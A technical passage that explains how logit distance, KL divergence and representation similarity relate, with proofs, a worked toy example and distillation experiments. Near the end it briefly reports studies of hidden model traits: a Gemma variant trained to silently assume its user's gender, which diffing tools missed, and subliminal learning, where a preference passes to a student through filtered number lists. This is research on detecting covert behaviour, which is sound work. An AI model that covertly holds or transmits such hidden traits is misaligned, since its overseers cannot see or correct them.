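The smallest eigenvalue matters because canonical correlation weights all directions equally, however little the logits vary along them. Suppose a model of width 2 has eigenvalues of 100 and 1. A second model could match the strong direction perfectly and vary slightly, in an unrelated way, along the weak one. The squared logit distance would be about 1, or 1% of the total variance, but the mean canonical correlation would be 0.5. The bound also gives 0.5, so it could not be better in this case.

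Language models also have weak directions, such as the dozen or so that made GPT-2 Small appear to have 757 dimensions instead of 768. These directions make μₘ so small that the bound is almost uninformative. But the inequality in the proof also applies to the strongest directions alone. The first r correlations have a mean of at least 1 − d²/(r·μᵣ), so for GPT-2 Small a researcher could set r to 757 and ignore the rest.

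The theorem also requires μₘ to be positive. This rules out GPT-2, because its final LayerNorm confines the differences between final states to m − 1 dimensions. Another version of the theorem measures both the spread of the logits and the correlations around zero instead of the mean. It covers models like GPT-2 as long as the final states themselves span all m dimensions.

### Comparing the distance with the spread of the logits

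In context 1 of the four-token example, the original model's logits are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 and the swapped model's are ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ, so the squared difference is 2ρ². The other contexts give the same value. Both eigenvalues of the original model's logit covariance are ρ².

| ρ | KL divergence | Squared logit distance | μ₁ and μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 18 | 9 |
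| 6 | 0.0148 | 72 | 36 |
| 12 | 0.00007 | 288 | 144 |

The bound on mean canonical correlation is 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0 in every row, and the true value is 0.5. The theorem is therefore correct but gives no information here, which is reasonable because the two models' final states do not match.

The top row shows that two models can have a small logit distance even when their final states don't match. When ρ is 0.01, both models give every token a probability close to ¼, and the distance between them is only 0.014, yet their final states are exactly as mismatched as in the other rows. In every row, the squared distance equals the total variance of the original logits, μ₁ + μ₂ = 2ρ². The swapped model's logits are therefore no better as estimates of the original model's logits than guessing 0 for every token in every context.

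The LLV distance includes this comparison because it divides the log-probabilities by their standard deviations, while users of the logit distance have to make it themselves. But a single badly matched token adds only its own squared difference to the logit distance, whereas it can determine the whole LLV distance.

### Models of different widths

The inequality for the canonical correlations also holds when the second model has a different width, m′. Two models have only as many canonical correlations as the narrower one has dimensions. If the second model is narrower, the correlations after the first m′ count as zero, and the inequality becomes

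d² ≥ μₘ′₊₁ + … + μₘ.

The squared distance between a narrow model and a wide one is therefore at least the total variance of the wide model's logits in their m − m′ weakest directions. In the four-token example, this lower bound is ρ² for a model of width 1. One model that reaches it copies the original logits in contexts 1 and 3 and gives all four tokens equal probability in contexts 2 and 4.

KL divergence has no such lower bound when predictions are nearly certain. If the unembedding vectors are spaced around a circle, a model of width 2 can give any token in its vocabulary a probability close to 1. It can then nearly match the predictions of a much wider model that is also nearly certain, even if the wider model's logits vary in hundreds of directions.

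If two models make exactly the same predictions, the wider one must leave its extra directions unused. The inequality extends this to nearly equal predictions. The wider model's logits may then vary in the extra directions, but their total variance there can't exceed d². Nielsen and colleagues call this an initial result, and most of their other theorems assume equal widths.

### Perfect correlations with different predictions

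A small logit distance, relative to the spread of the logits, guarantees a high canonical correlation, but the reverse is not true, as doubling the toy model's final states showed. Two models with perfect correlations can disagree about the top token in every context. If we rotate every final state in the original four-token model by 90 degrees and leave the unembedding vectors unchanged, both correlations are 1, but the rotated model completes all four contexts incorrectly, with "Paris", "seven", "blue" and "tea". The squared logit distance is 4ρ², twice that of the swapped model.

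Nielsen and colleagues give a similar example with five labels, in which they rotate the final states by 45 degrees one way and the unembedding vectors by 45 degrees the other way. They also construct two models that have identical final states and a KL divergence of only 0.002, but whose unembedding vectors have a mean canonical correlation of 0.67. Four of the eight labels occur only in equally likely pairs, as "tea" and "coffee" might. When a pair occurs, the final state lies midway between the pair's two unembedding vectors, so swapping the vectors leaves both probabilities the same. In other contexts the swap changes the two labels' probabilities, but these are tiny.

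Fitting a matrix to each layer and checking that the two matrices are compatible does not fix this. Let B̃ be the best linear map from the second model's final states to the first's, and B the best linear map for the unembedding vectors. If the two models' predictions are equal, BᵀB̃ is the identity matrix. If the predictions are only close, how far BᵀB̃ is from the identity depends on the second model's coordinates. For example, suppose BᵀB̃ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9. A change of coordinates that leaves all predictions the same can add an arbitrarily large off-diagonal entry. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the logit distance can limit how far BᵀB̃ is from the identity.

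A weaker guarantee still holds. If we apply B̃ to the second model's final states and B to its unembedding vectors, the resulting model is within 2d of the first. Together, the two matrices produce roughly the first model's logits, even though they may look incompatible.

### Averaging over every choice of tokens

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a measure that takes both layers into account, the linear identifiability dissimilarity. It goes back to the proof of the identifiability theorem, which builds the matrix A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ from the unembedding differences of m tokens and a pivot. When predictions are equal, every usable choice of tokens gives the same matrix. When they are not, different choices give different matrices, and nothing singles out one of them as correct. The new measure uses all of them. For each pivot and each set of m other tokens, it takes the average over contexts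 of

‖f(x) − A f′(x)‖²,

then averages over all the choices and takes the square root.

In the four-token example, choosing "tea", "Paris" and "seven" gives a matrix that maps the swapped model's state for context 1, (1, 0), to (0.5, −0.5). Replacing "seven" with "blue" gives a matrix that maps it to (1.5, 0.5). The correct answer in both cases is (1, 0). There are twelve ways to choose a pivot and two other tokens, but only four different matrices, because three tokens give the same matrix whichever of them is the pivot. All four matrices have a mean squared misfit of 1.5, so the dissimilarity is the square root of 1.5, or 1.22, for every ρ. This is a poor match, since the final states have length 1. The best-fitting matrix would have a mean squared misfit of only 0.5, but it would not take the unembedding vectors into account.

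The definition requires L to be invertible for every choice of tokens, an assumption known as general position. In a model of width 2, this means that no three unembedding vectors lie on one line. The four vectors in the example satisfy it because they are the corners of a square. General position is stricter than the diversity condition, which requires only one suitable set of tokens. Two tokens with identical vectors are enough to violate general position. Nielsen and colleagues argue that random vectors in many dimensions are very likely to satisfy it.

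For any choice of tokens, multiplying the misfit by Lᵀ gives

Lᵀ(f(x) − A f′(x)) = Lᵀf(x) − L′ᵀf′(x),

which is the list of differences between the two models' log-ratios for those tokens. If the misfit is zero for every choice and context, all the log-ratios agree and the predictions are equal. If the predictions are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the misfit, because Lᵀ is invertible. The dissimilarity is therefore zero exactly when the logit distance is zero. Canonical correlation lacks this property. In the example with equally likely pairs, the matrix built from three of the four unpaired labels is the identity and fits perfectly, but choices that include the swapped labels reveal the mismatch.

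The same equation leads to a bound. The smallest singular value of L is the smallest factor by which Lᵀ can scale the length of a vector. If σ is the lowest such value over all choices, the misfit can be at most 1/σ times as large as the disagreement in log-ratios. Averaging over the choices gives

dissimilarity ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) · d/σ.

The square root appears because d includes all the tokens in the vocabulary, while each choice uses only a few of them. In the four-token example, σ is 0.874ρ and d is 1.414ρ, so ρ cancels again and the bound is 1.87, compared with a true value of 1.22.

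For a language model, the bound is probably far too loose to use. GPT-2 Small has more than 10^1,700 sets of 768 tokens for each pivot, and σ depends on the worst of them. Some of these sets must be very nearly linearly dependent, which makes σ tiny. Even calculating the dissimilarity is impossible at that scale. For image classifiers with 100 labels and a width of 50, each pivot has about 5 × 10²⁸ sets, and Nielsen and colleagues sampled 200 of them. They point out that a sample of this size probably includes every label at least once, but it could still miss a few nearly dependent sets with misfits large enough to change the average.

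The dissimilarity also depends on the first model's coordinates. Doubling that model's final states and halving its unembedding vectors leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the dissimilarity. Researchers can use the dissimilarity to rank several models by how well they match one reference model, but they cannot compare scores computed with different reference models.

### Infinite distances and noisy tokens

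The logit distance between two models can be infinite, but only if there are infinitely many contexts and the final states can be arbitrarily long. The squared differences can then grow faster than the contexts' probabilities shrink. A probability floor prevents this, and Nielsen and colleagues show that a model has such a floor exactly when its final states are bounded. The final normalisation bounds them in most language models, so an infinite distance is mainly a concern for other models in the family.

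The equal weighting of tokens causes a more practical problem. Suppose two models with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens differ in some context only by random noise of about 0.1 on every logit. The squared logit distance is then about 500, and the KL divergence is about 0.005. Now suppose instead that the models agree on every logit except the most likely token's. The first model gives that token a probability of 0.9, and the second lowers its logit by 2, which reduces its probability to 0.55. A user would notice this difference much sooner, and the KL divergence is higher, at 0.29, but the squared logit distance is only about 4.

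The logits of very improbable tokens may well be noisy, because training hardly corrects them any further. When a token does not come next in the training text, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit equals the probability that the model gave it, so it is close to zero for a very improbable token. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring improbable labels can lose the structure of a model's representations, but including them can mean copying noise if that structure is not meaningful.

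The objection is stronger when someone trains a model to reduce the distance than when someone only measures it. A model computes the logits of probable and improbable tokens from the same final state. If two models assign different logits to thousands of improbable tokens, their final states or their unembedding vectors differ. A linear probe might detect this difference even if no user ever would, but we can't tell from the distance whether it matters.

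### When only a few probabilities are available

Calculating the logit distance requires two models with the same vocabulary and the log-probability each assigns to every token. Anyone with both models' weights can calculate it, but commercial APIs usually return only a few log-probabilities. OpenAI provides them for up to the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, gives the same maximum for Google's Gemini. Some models may offer less because, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for the API's options varies, particularly among newer reasoning models.

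Twenty tokens would be 0.04% of GPT-2's vocabulary. The log-ratios between them are exact, because the log-ratio of two tokens does not depend on any other token, so an outsider could compute part of the Aitchison distance. But a distance restricted to the most probable tokens, like KL divergence, largely misses differences among the less probable ones. In context 1 of the four-token example, the two models assign exactly the same probabilities to "tea" and "Paris", so an API that returned only those two tokens would hide the swap completely. OpenAI and Google have also made it harder to recover the missing logits with the method Carlini and colleagues used.

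An outsider without log-probabilities can compare only the text that the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two automated methods for doing this on a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Using responses to 1,000 real users' prompts, both methods found that the altered model wrote shorter, less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption, which never appeared in the responses. In a separate test, the researchers used KL divergence to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and these mostly reflected formatting differences.

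## When KL divergence does give a guarantee

Training reduces KL divergence rather than logit distance, so a guarantee that started from KL divergence would be easier to use. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proved one for models with a probability floor, meaning that the model gives every token a probability of at least some fixed τ > 0 in every context. The swapped four-token model had a small KL divergence because it disagreed with the original only about tokens that became ever less probable, and a fixed floor stops probabilities from shrinking in this way.

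### What a floor requires

Bounded final states guarantee a floor on the probabilities because they limit the size of the logits. The vocabulary is finite, so the unembedding vectors have a maximum length G. If no final state is longer than R, every logit lies between −RG and RG, so every probability is at least e^(−2RG)/k. If the final states can be arbitrarily long and the unembedding differences span all m dimensions, there is no floor. Each long state then creates a large logit gap between some pair of tokens, and the less likely token's probability falls towards zero as the states get longer.

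Final normalisation therefore gives most language models a floor on token probabilities, but the formula may guarantee only a tiny one. For a model of width m = 768, RMS normalisation gives final states a length of about √m ≈ 27.7. If the longest unembedding vector has length 1 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the guaranteed floor is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

Mixing a model's predictions with a uniform distribution imposes a higher floor. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this for language models under the name "prediction smoothing".

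The 2023 paper needed a limit on the loss for any one token, because that loss grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. With a weight of α on the uniform distribution over the k possible tokens, every token has a probability of at least α/k, so its loss is at most log(k/α), as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) states.

Smoothing does not help here, because it reduces the logit distance but leaves the final states as mismatched as before. With ρ at 12 and a weight of 1% on the uniform distribution, the original and swapped four-token models both give "seven" and "blue" a probability of about 0.0025 after "He poured a cup of", and the squared logit distance falls from 288 to about 0.00001. The bounds that link logit distance to final states do not apply to the smoothed predictions, because no softmax model of width 2 could produce them.

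### Bounds in both directions

Theorem 3.3 of Nielsen and colleagues has two halves. For any two models, with or without a floor,

d² ≥ 2 · d_KL,

where d is the logit distance. If both models have a floor τ below 1/3, then also

d² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) · d_KL.

To see why the lower half holds, let h again be the change in the logits from one model to the other, and imagine making the change gradually. The KL divergence starts at zero with zero slope, and its second derivative is the variance of h, weighted by the token probabilities at that stage. This variance is at most the sum of the squares of h, so the KL divergence is at most half that sum. (The variance is in fact at most half the sum of squares, so the 2 in the theorem could be a 4.)

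For the upper half, let x be the ratio p(y | x)/p′(y | x) for one token in a fixed context, and write p and p′ for the two probabilities. Because each model's probabilities sum to one, the KL divergence in that context equals

Σ p′ · (x log x − x + 1).

No term in this sum is negative, so disagreement about one token cannot cancel disagreement about another. Each p′ is at least τ, so without the weights the sum would be at most KL/τ, which is where the factor 1/τ comes from. In the worst case, the models disagree only about tokens with p′ = τ, which get the smallest possible weight in the KL divergence.

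The floor also keeps x between τ and 1/τ. Nielsen and colleagues show that in this range log²x is at most 4 log²τ times (x log x − x + 1). Summing this inequality over the tokens bounds the sum of squared differences between log-probabilities. Centring the log-probabilities cannot increase that sum, so the same bound holds for the squared logit distance.

A slightly different argument removes the logarithm. If x is at least 1, log²x is at most 2(x log x − x + 1), and if x is below 1, it is at most 2(x log x − x + 1)/x. Both sides are equal at x = 1, and differentiating shows that the inequalities hold elsewhere. Since p′ and p = xp′ are both at least τ, log²x is in either case at most 2/τ times the token's term in the KL divergence. Therefore

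d² ≤ (2/τ) · d_KL.

The table applies both upper bounds to the four-token example.

| ρ | Floor τ | KL divergence | True d² | Bound with 4 log²τ/τ | Bound with 2/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00225 | 0.129 | 18 | 8,500 | 115 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | 0.0148 | 72 | 1.4 million | 4,800 |
| 12 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00007 | 288 | 4.5 billion | 3.9 million |

Each pair of models has a floor, but the floor falls faster than the KL divergence as the unembedding vectors grow, so both bounds get worse. The KL divergence forces the logit distance to zero only if the same floor holds for the whole sequence of models.

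### Why the factor 1/τ has to stay

Suppose there are two tokens, and the first model gives the rarer one probability 2τ while the second gives it τ. The squared logit distance is about 0.24 however small τ is, because the log-ratio differs by about log 2 between the models. The KL divergence is about 0.39τ. A bound that holds for all models with a floor of τ must therefore multiply the KL divergence by at least about 0.6/τ.

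Nielsen and colleagues use this example to show that their bound is tight up to logarithmic terms. They add that the Jensen–Shannon divergence would do no better. This symmetric measure is the mean of the KL divergences from each model's predictions to the average of the two models' predictions. In the example it is about 0.085τ, so it also shrinks in proportion to τ.

### A floor on only one model

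If only p, the model whose probabilities weight the KL divergence, has a floor, a weaker bound holds in each context:

squared logit distance ≤ (12 log²τ / τ) · KL + (9/τ²) · KL².

The squared term is unavoidable. Suppose p assigns probability τ to a token, and the token's probability under p′ approaches zero. The KL divergence grows in proportion to τ times the fall in log-probability, while the squared logit distance grows in proportion to the square of that fall.

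This bound does not extend to averages over contexts, because a small average KL divergence does not limit the average of its square. If the KL divergence is 1,000 in one context in a million and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.001, but the average of its square is 1. If it is 100,000 in one context in ten billion and zero elsewhere, its average falls to 0.00001, but the average of its square is still 1.

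The paper's main text gives a constrained student as an example of a single model with a floor. A student is a model trained to reproduce the predictions of another model, its teacher. But the usual training objective weights the KL divergence by the teacher's probabilities, so the lemma requires the teacher to have the floor. If the student alone had a floor, the teacher could give a token a probability arbitrarily close to zero while the student gave it τ. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the KL divergence would then stay below about τ while the logit distance grew without limit.

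### From KL divergence to representations

Combining the upper half of the theorem with the earlier bound on the linear identifiability dissimilarity gives Corollary 3.10:

dissimilarity ≤ √(2m/(k − 1)) · (2|log τ|/√τ) · √d_KL / σ.

As before, σ is the smallest singular value over all choices of tokens, and the unembedding vectors must be in general position. In the four-token example with ρ = 3, this bound is 41, while the true dissimilarity is 1.22. Using 2/τ instead lowers the bound to 4.7. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires reducing the KL divergence to a quarter of its value.

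The KL divergence is also too large to guarantee an informative bound on mean canonical correlation. With ρ = 3, the bound is informative only if the squared logit distance is below 18. To guarantee that, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.0003 with the published factor, or below 0.02 with 2/τ, but it is 0.129.

### How improbable real models make tokens

The probabilities of k tokens sum to one, so τ cannot exceed 1/k. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this makes the published factor at least 23.6 million, so guaranteeing a squared logit distance of at most 1 requires a KL divergence below about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The factor is this small only if both models give every token the same probability in every context, which would make them useless for predicting text.

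Real floors lie below 1/k by an amount that depends on the least probable tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes a language model's predictions as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, since putting a little probability on every word helps keep the KL divergence low. If the uniform part had 1% weight, GPT-2's floor would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

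Measurements of logits suggest lower floors. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) ranked tokens by the probabilities that models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families gave them in passages from ten books. Over the top 2,000 tokens, probability was roughly proportional to rank raised to a power between −1.4 and −1.7. Extending the curve for the largest GPT-2 to the last rank gives that token about 10⁻⁷ times the top token's probability. This is a long extrapolation from an average curve. The true floor is probably lower, because τ depends on the least probable token in the most extreme context.

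Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, found that most tokens' logits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct follow a bell curve, with the top token's logit at least about 10 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.9, which they treat as typical, a token with an average logit would have a probability of at most e⁻¹⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and roughly half the vocabulary would be below that. A bell curve of logits spreads the small probabilities over several orders of magnitude, so the tail isn't close to uniform.

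The next table shows how small the KL divergence must be to guarantee a squared logit distance of at most 1. The last two probability floors are optimistic, since both models would give some tokens lower probabilities.

| Assumed floor | τ | KL needed with 4 log²τ/τ | KL needed with 2/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible for 50,257 tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GPT-2's last-ranked token, extrapolated | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
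| Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average token | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

A squared distance of 1 is a strict target for a large vocabulary, because it means a typical difference of only 0.0045 per logit. If we allow a typical difference of 0.1, the target squared distance for GPT-2 rises to about 500. With a floor of 10⁻⁷, the KL divergence must still be below 0.000025, even with the sharper factor.

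An experiment by Narashiman and colleagues illustrates how small this threshold is. They kept the 500 highest logits of the largest GPT-2 in each context and replaced the other 49,757 with values from a fitted two-parameter curve. The mean KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.03, more than a thousand times the threshold.

The guarantee holds in the limit. If a sequence of model pairs shares one floor and the KL divergence goes to zero, the logit distance also goes to zero. The final states then approach a linear match, provided that the first model's logits keep varying in all m directions. But the bound is informative only once the KL divergence falls to roughly the size of τ, which for language models is probably below one in a hundred million. The theorem therefore does not rule out that two language models with a KL divergence of 0.01 have last layers with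 no linear relation at all.

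## What distilled models inherit from their teachers

Developers make small, cheap versions of large models by distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Training usually reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, but at realistic values this guarantees nothing about the student's last-layer representations. When Nielsen and colleagues distilled image classifiers this way in 2026, the students classified images about as well as their teachers but had very different last-layer representations. Students trained to match the teachers' logits had representations much more similar to the teachers'.

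### Two ways to copy a teacher

In the version of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student minimises the sum of its cross-entropy on the true labels and the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to its own. The main alternative is to compare the logits directly, using either the squared distance or the sum of the absolute differences. Ba and Caruana used this approach in 2014, and Kim and colleagues compared it with the KL divergence approach in 2021.

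The losses differ in how strongly they correct each logit. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to a student's logit is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. For the squared error, it is twice the difference between the two logits. Suppose the original four-token model is the teacher, the swapped one is the student, and ρ is 12. After "He poured a cup of", the student's logit for "seven" is 12 too high. The derivative is 24 for the squared error but 0.000006 for the KL divergence, so KL training would barely correct the error.

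Many recipes soften both models' predictions by dividing the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the four-token example, a temperature of 4 reduces ρ from 12 to 3 and raises the KL divergence from 0.00007 to 0.129. At a temperature of 2, the KL divergence is still only 0.0148. As T grows, all tokens become about equally likely, and T² times the KL divergence approaches the squared logit distance divided by 2k. KL distillation at a very high temperature is therefore a form of logit matching.

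Nielsen and colleagues tested the absolute error as well as the squared error because it makes training more stable. It also limits the logit distance. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, no centred logit can differ between them by more than 2|log τ|, so

d² ≤ 2|log τ| · (average absolute error),

where the absolute error is summed over tokens and averaged over contexts. For a τ of 10⁻⁷, the factor is 32. The corresponding factor in the published bound for KL divergence is about 10 billion.

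### Concepts that a linear probe can read

To study what a student inherits, Nielsen and colleagues define a concept as a rule that gives each context x a probability p(c | x) for each of C possible values c. For the language of a text, the values might be English, French and German. The concept is linearly encoded in f if there are weights w_c and constants b_c such that

p(c | x) = exp(w_c·f(x) + b_c) / Σ exp(w_j·f(x) + b_j)

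for every context, where the sum runs over all C values. A linear probe can then reproduce the concept's probabilities exactly. This is stricter than picking the right value every time, and a concept whose values are completely certain does not qualify, because softmax never gives a probability of 0 or 1.

Suppose the teacher linearly encodes a concept. Theorem 4.3 limits how badly the best linear probe on the student can do:

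KL divergence from the concept to the best student probe ≤ ½ ‖A‖² d².

Here d is the logit distance between teacher and student. The matrix A expresses the teacher's probe in terms of the teacher's logits, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

The proof constructs a probe for the student. The teacher's unembedding vectors span all m dimensions, so each w_c is a weighted sum of them, and the weights form a column of A. The probe's score w_c·f(x) is then the same weighted sum of the teacher's logits. The student's probe applies these weights to the student's unembedding vectors, so the student can have a different width from the teacher. The two probes' scores differ by Aᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)), whose length is at most ‖A‖ times the distance between the teacher's and student's logits. The KL divergence between two softmax distributions is at most half the squared distance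 between their scores, and averaging over contexts gives the theorem.

In the four-token example, the concept could be "the next word is a name or a number", which is true of "Paris" and "seven" but not of "tea" and "blue". A probe with weights (−2, 2) on the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88 in every context. In the swapped model, the final states for "Paris" and "seven" are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those for "tea" and "blue" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). No line separates the two pairs, and the best probe gives each answer a probability of 0.5 in every context. Its KL divergence from the concept is 0.33, while the theorem's limit is 2 for every ρ.

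A limit of 2 is uninformative here, because a probe that ignores the model and gives all C values equal probability never has a KL divergence above log C, which is 0.69 for a yes-or-no concept. The theorem is useful only when its limit is below log C. Its guarantee is also weaker for some concepts than others, because ‖A‖ is large for a concept that the teacher encodes along directions in which its unembedding vectors differ little.

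### Distilling image classifiers

Nielsen and colleagues ran the same comparison on three datasets. They trained five teachers for each dataset and, for each teacher and each loss, five students from different random seeds. The students learned only from their teacher's outputs. All measurements used test data.

The first dataset, Synth, consists of points in a plane, arranged in spirals and divided into seven classes. Teachers and students were small networks with final states of width 2. The second, CIFAR-100, contains small photographs in 100 classes. The teachers were ResNet50 networks and the students were smaller ResNet18s, all with final states of width 50. The third, SUB, contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 species. Each picture is also labelled with the attribute that the dataset's makers altered, such as the colour of the breast, out of 33 attributes in all. Teachers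 and students both took features from an existing image model, DINOv2, as input and had final states of width 10.

The teachers' label accuracy was 0.999 on Synth, 0.540 on CIFAR-100 and 0.915 on SUB.

| Dataset | Student's loss | Label accuracy | KL from teacher | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77.0 | 0.58 | 6.07 |
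| Synth | Absolute error | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 | 0.17 |
| Synth | Squared error | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute error | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL | 0.929 | 0.645 | 373 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| SUB | Absolute error | 0.922 | 0.151 | 34.0 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
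| SUB | Squared error | 0.919 | 0.173 | 32.0 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The last column is the linear identifiability dissimilarity. For Synth, the paper's summary table gives 49.5 for the KL students and 1.44 for the absolute-error students, but its full results give 6.07 and 0.17. The KL students do far worse in both.

The researchers also trained linear probes on SUB to read the altered attribute from the final states. The probes were right 92% of the time on the teachers, 75% on the absolute-error students, 72% on the squared-error students and 6% on the KL students. Guessing would be right 3% of the time. Yet the KL students were slightly better than their teachers at naming the species.

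Plots of the Synth models show a rearrangement much like the one in the four-token example. The final states of class 1 lie next to those of classes 2 and 6 in one teacher and in the absolute-error student, but not in the KL student.

In another test on SUB, with a single teacher, the researchers varied the students' width from 2 to 10. KL students matched the teacher's label accuracy at a width of 3, while logit-matching students needed at least 6. As width increased, the attribute became easier to read in the logit-matching students but barely easier in the KL students. This fits the earlier result that a narrow model can come close to a wide one in KL divergence but not in logit distance.

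### Does the choice of loss explain the gap?

A direct test of the theory would compare students with equally small KL divergences from their teachers. On Synth and SUB, however, the students that matched logits ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. On SUB it was 0.15 for the absolute-error students and 0.65 for the KL students. The KL students were therefore far from minimising their own loss, perhaps because they trained slowly or overfitted. A KL student that reached 0.15 might have had a better last layer.

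The two explanations overlap because both depend on KL divergence weighting each label by its probability. This weighting makes training correct improbable labels slowly, and it also weakens the theoretical guarantee. But longer training or a higher temperature might fix an optimisation problem, whereas the theorem's mismatched models exist however well one optimises. One could separate the explanations by taking a student that has already matched the teacher's logits, continuing to train it on KL divergence alone, and checking whether its final states drift away from the teacher's.

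CIFAR-100 offers a better comparison because the students' KL divergences were nearly equal, at 1.29 for the KL students and 1.33 and 1.32 for the others. The choice of loss still made a clear difference to the last layer, with a canonical correlation of 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the others. But a KL divergence of 1.3 is large, and none of these students predicted nearly the same probabilities as their teachers. The Synth KL students, with a KL divergence of 0.046, come closest to the case the theorem describes.

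The dissimilarity scores on CIFAR-100 should be read with some caution. The two kinds of logit-matching students had almost the same logit distance and canonical correlation, but their dissimilarities differed by a factor of seven. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the absolute-error students' unembedding vectors may produce matrices with smaller singular values. This would affect the score only if it inverts the student's matrices rather than the teacher's. The score would then depend on the student's choice of coordinates, which canonical correlation does not.

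The collapse on SUB is also partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers trained the teachers on both attributes and species, so the teachers' final states contained attribute information that wasn't needed to name the species. The students never saw the attribute labels and could learn about the attributes only from the 33 species logits. When a teacher is nearly certain of the species, most of the attribute information in those logits is in the relative scores of the other 32 species, which KL divergence almost ignores. KL distillation should preserve a concept much better when it affects which labels are probable, as the language of a text affects which word comes next.

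Theorem 4.3 does not fully explain the logit-matching students' success either. With 33 attribute values, its bound is informative only below log 33, or about 3.5. At a logit distance of 32, the bound is that low only if ‖A‖ is less than about 0.08. The measured accuracies are stronger evidence than the bound for choosing a loss.

### Distilled language models

Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work and caution that matching logits might make students copy noise in the scores of improbable tokens. Other studies from 2026 have examined the internals of distilled language models, but none of those described below compares students trained with KL divergence to students trained to match logits.

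Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Pythia-410M, an open language model of width 1,024, into five students with widths from 128 to 1,024. They used KL divergence at a temperature of 2. The students' predictions remained far from the teacher's. After 30,000 training steps, the KL divergence per token was 1.32 for the narrowest student and 0.59 for the one as wide as the teacher. Sarkar and Deka then trained linear probes for six concepts, including whether a text is in French, contains code or concerns medicine. The probes' accuracy on the narrowest student differed from their accuracy on the teacher by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

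This contrasts sharply with the 6% on SUB, but the concepts are of a different kind. Whether a text is French or contains code changes which tokens are likely to come next, so a student can hardly reduce its KL divergence without representing these properties. A language model trained on ordinary text without a teacher would probably represent them too, so the result does not show that the student inherited them. In addition, the probes read layer 12 of 24, to which the theorems do not apply.

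*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with the same width and half as many layers. It measures the similarity of the two models' layers with linear CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations and uniform scaling. The score was 0.9998 for the first layers and 0.79 for the last. The last-layer score is lower than one might expect, since the student started from a copy of every other layer of its teacher and trained partly on the teacher's predictions. But unlike canonical correlation, CKA also falls when one model's states are a version of the other's stretched more in some directions than in others. A score of 0.79 therefore doesn't show how far the two last layers are from a linear match.

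The student's predictions were not very close to the teacher's either. On simple children's stories, its cross-entropy was 0.42 higher than the teacher's. Given a sentence in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives an object to the other, GPT-2 preferred the correct recipient 95% of the time, while DistilGPT-2 did so only 35%, which is worse than guessing. A failure on such a narrow task would barely change an average over ordinary text.

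Developers who have the teacher's weights can train the student to match its internal states directly. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), these methods usually add a term for selected layers to the ordinary output loss. For language models compressed to 4-bit numbers, *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) adds a term that rewards a high CKA with the teacher. Its output loss is a KL divergence over only the teacher's 8,192 highest logits in each context. This saves memory but leaves the remaining logits unconstrained, so training relies more on the CKA term.

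### What shared starting weights add

A student can also inherit traits that its teacher's outputs do not seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model made to prefer a particular animal could pass on that preference through lists of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal, then fine-tuned a student on the lists, and the student came to prefer the same animal. They called this effect subliminal learning, and it occurred when teacher and student had started from the same weights but not when they had been initialised independently.

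Cloud and colleagues also devised a small version with handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student was never trained on digits or digit labels, it recognised digits with an average accuracy of 55%, against 10% for guessing.

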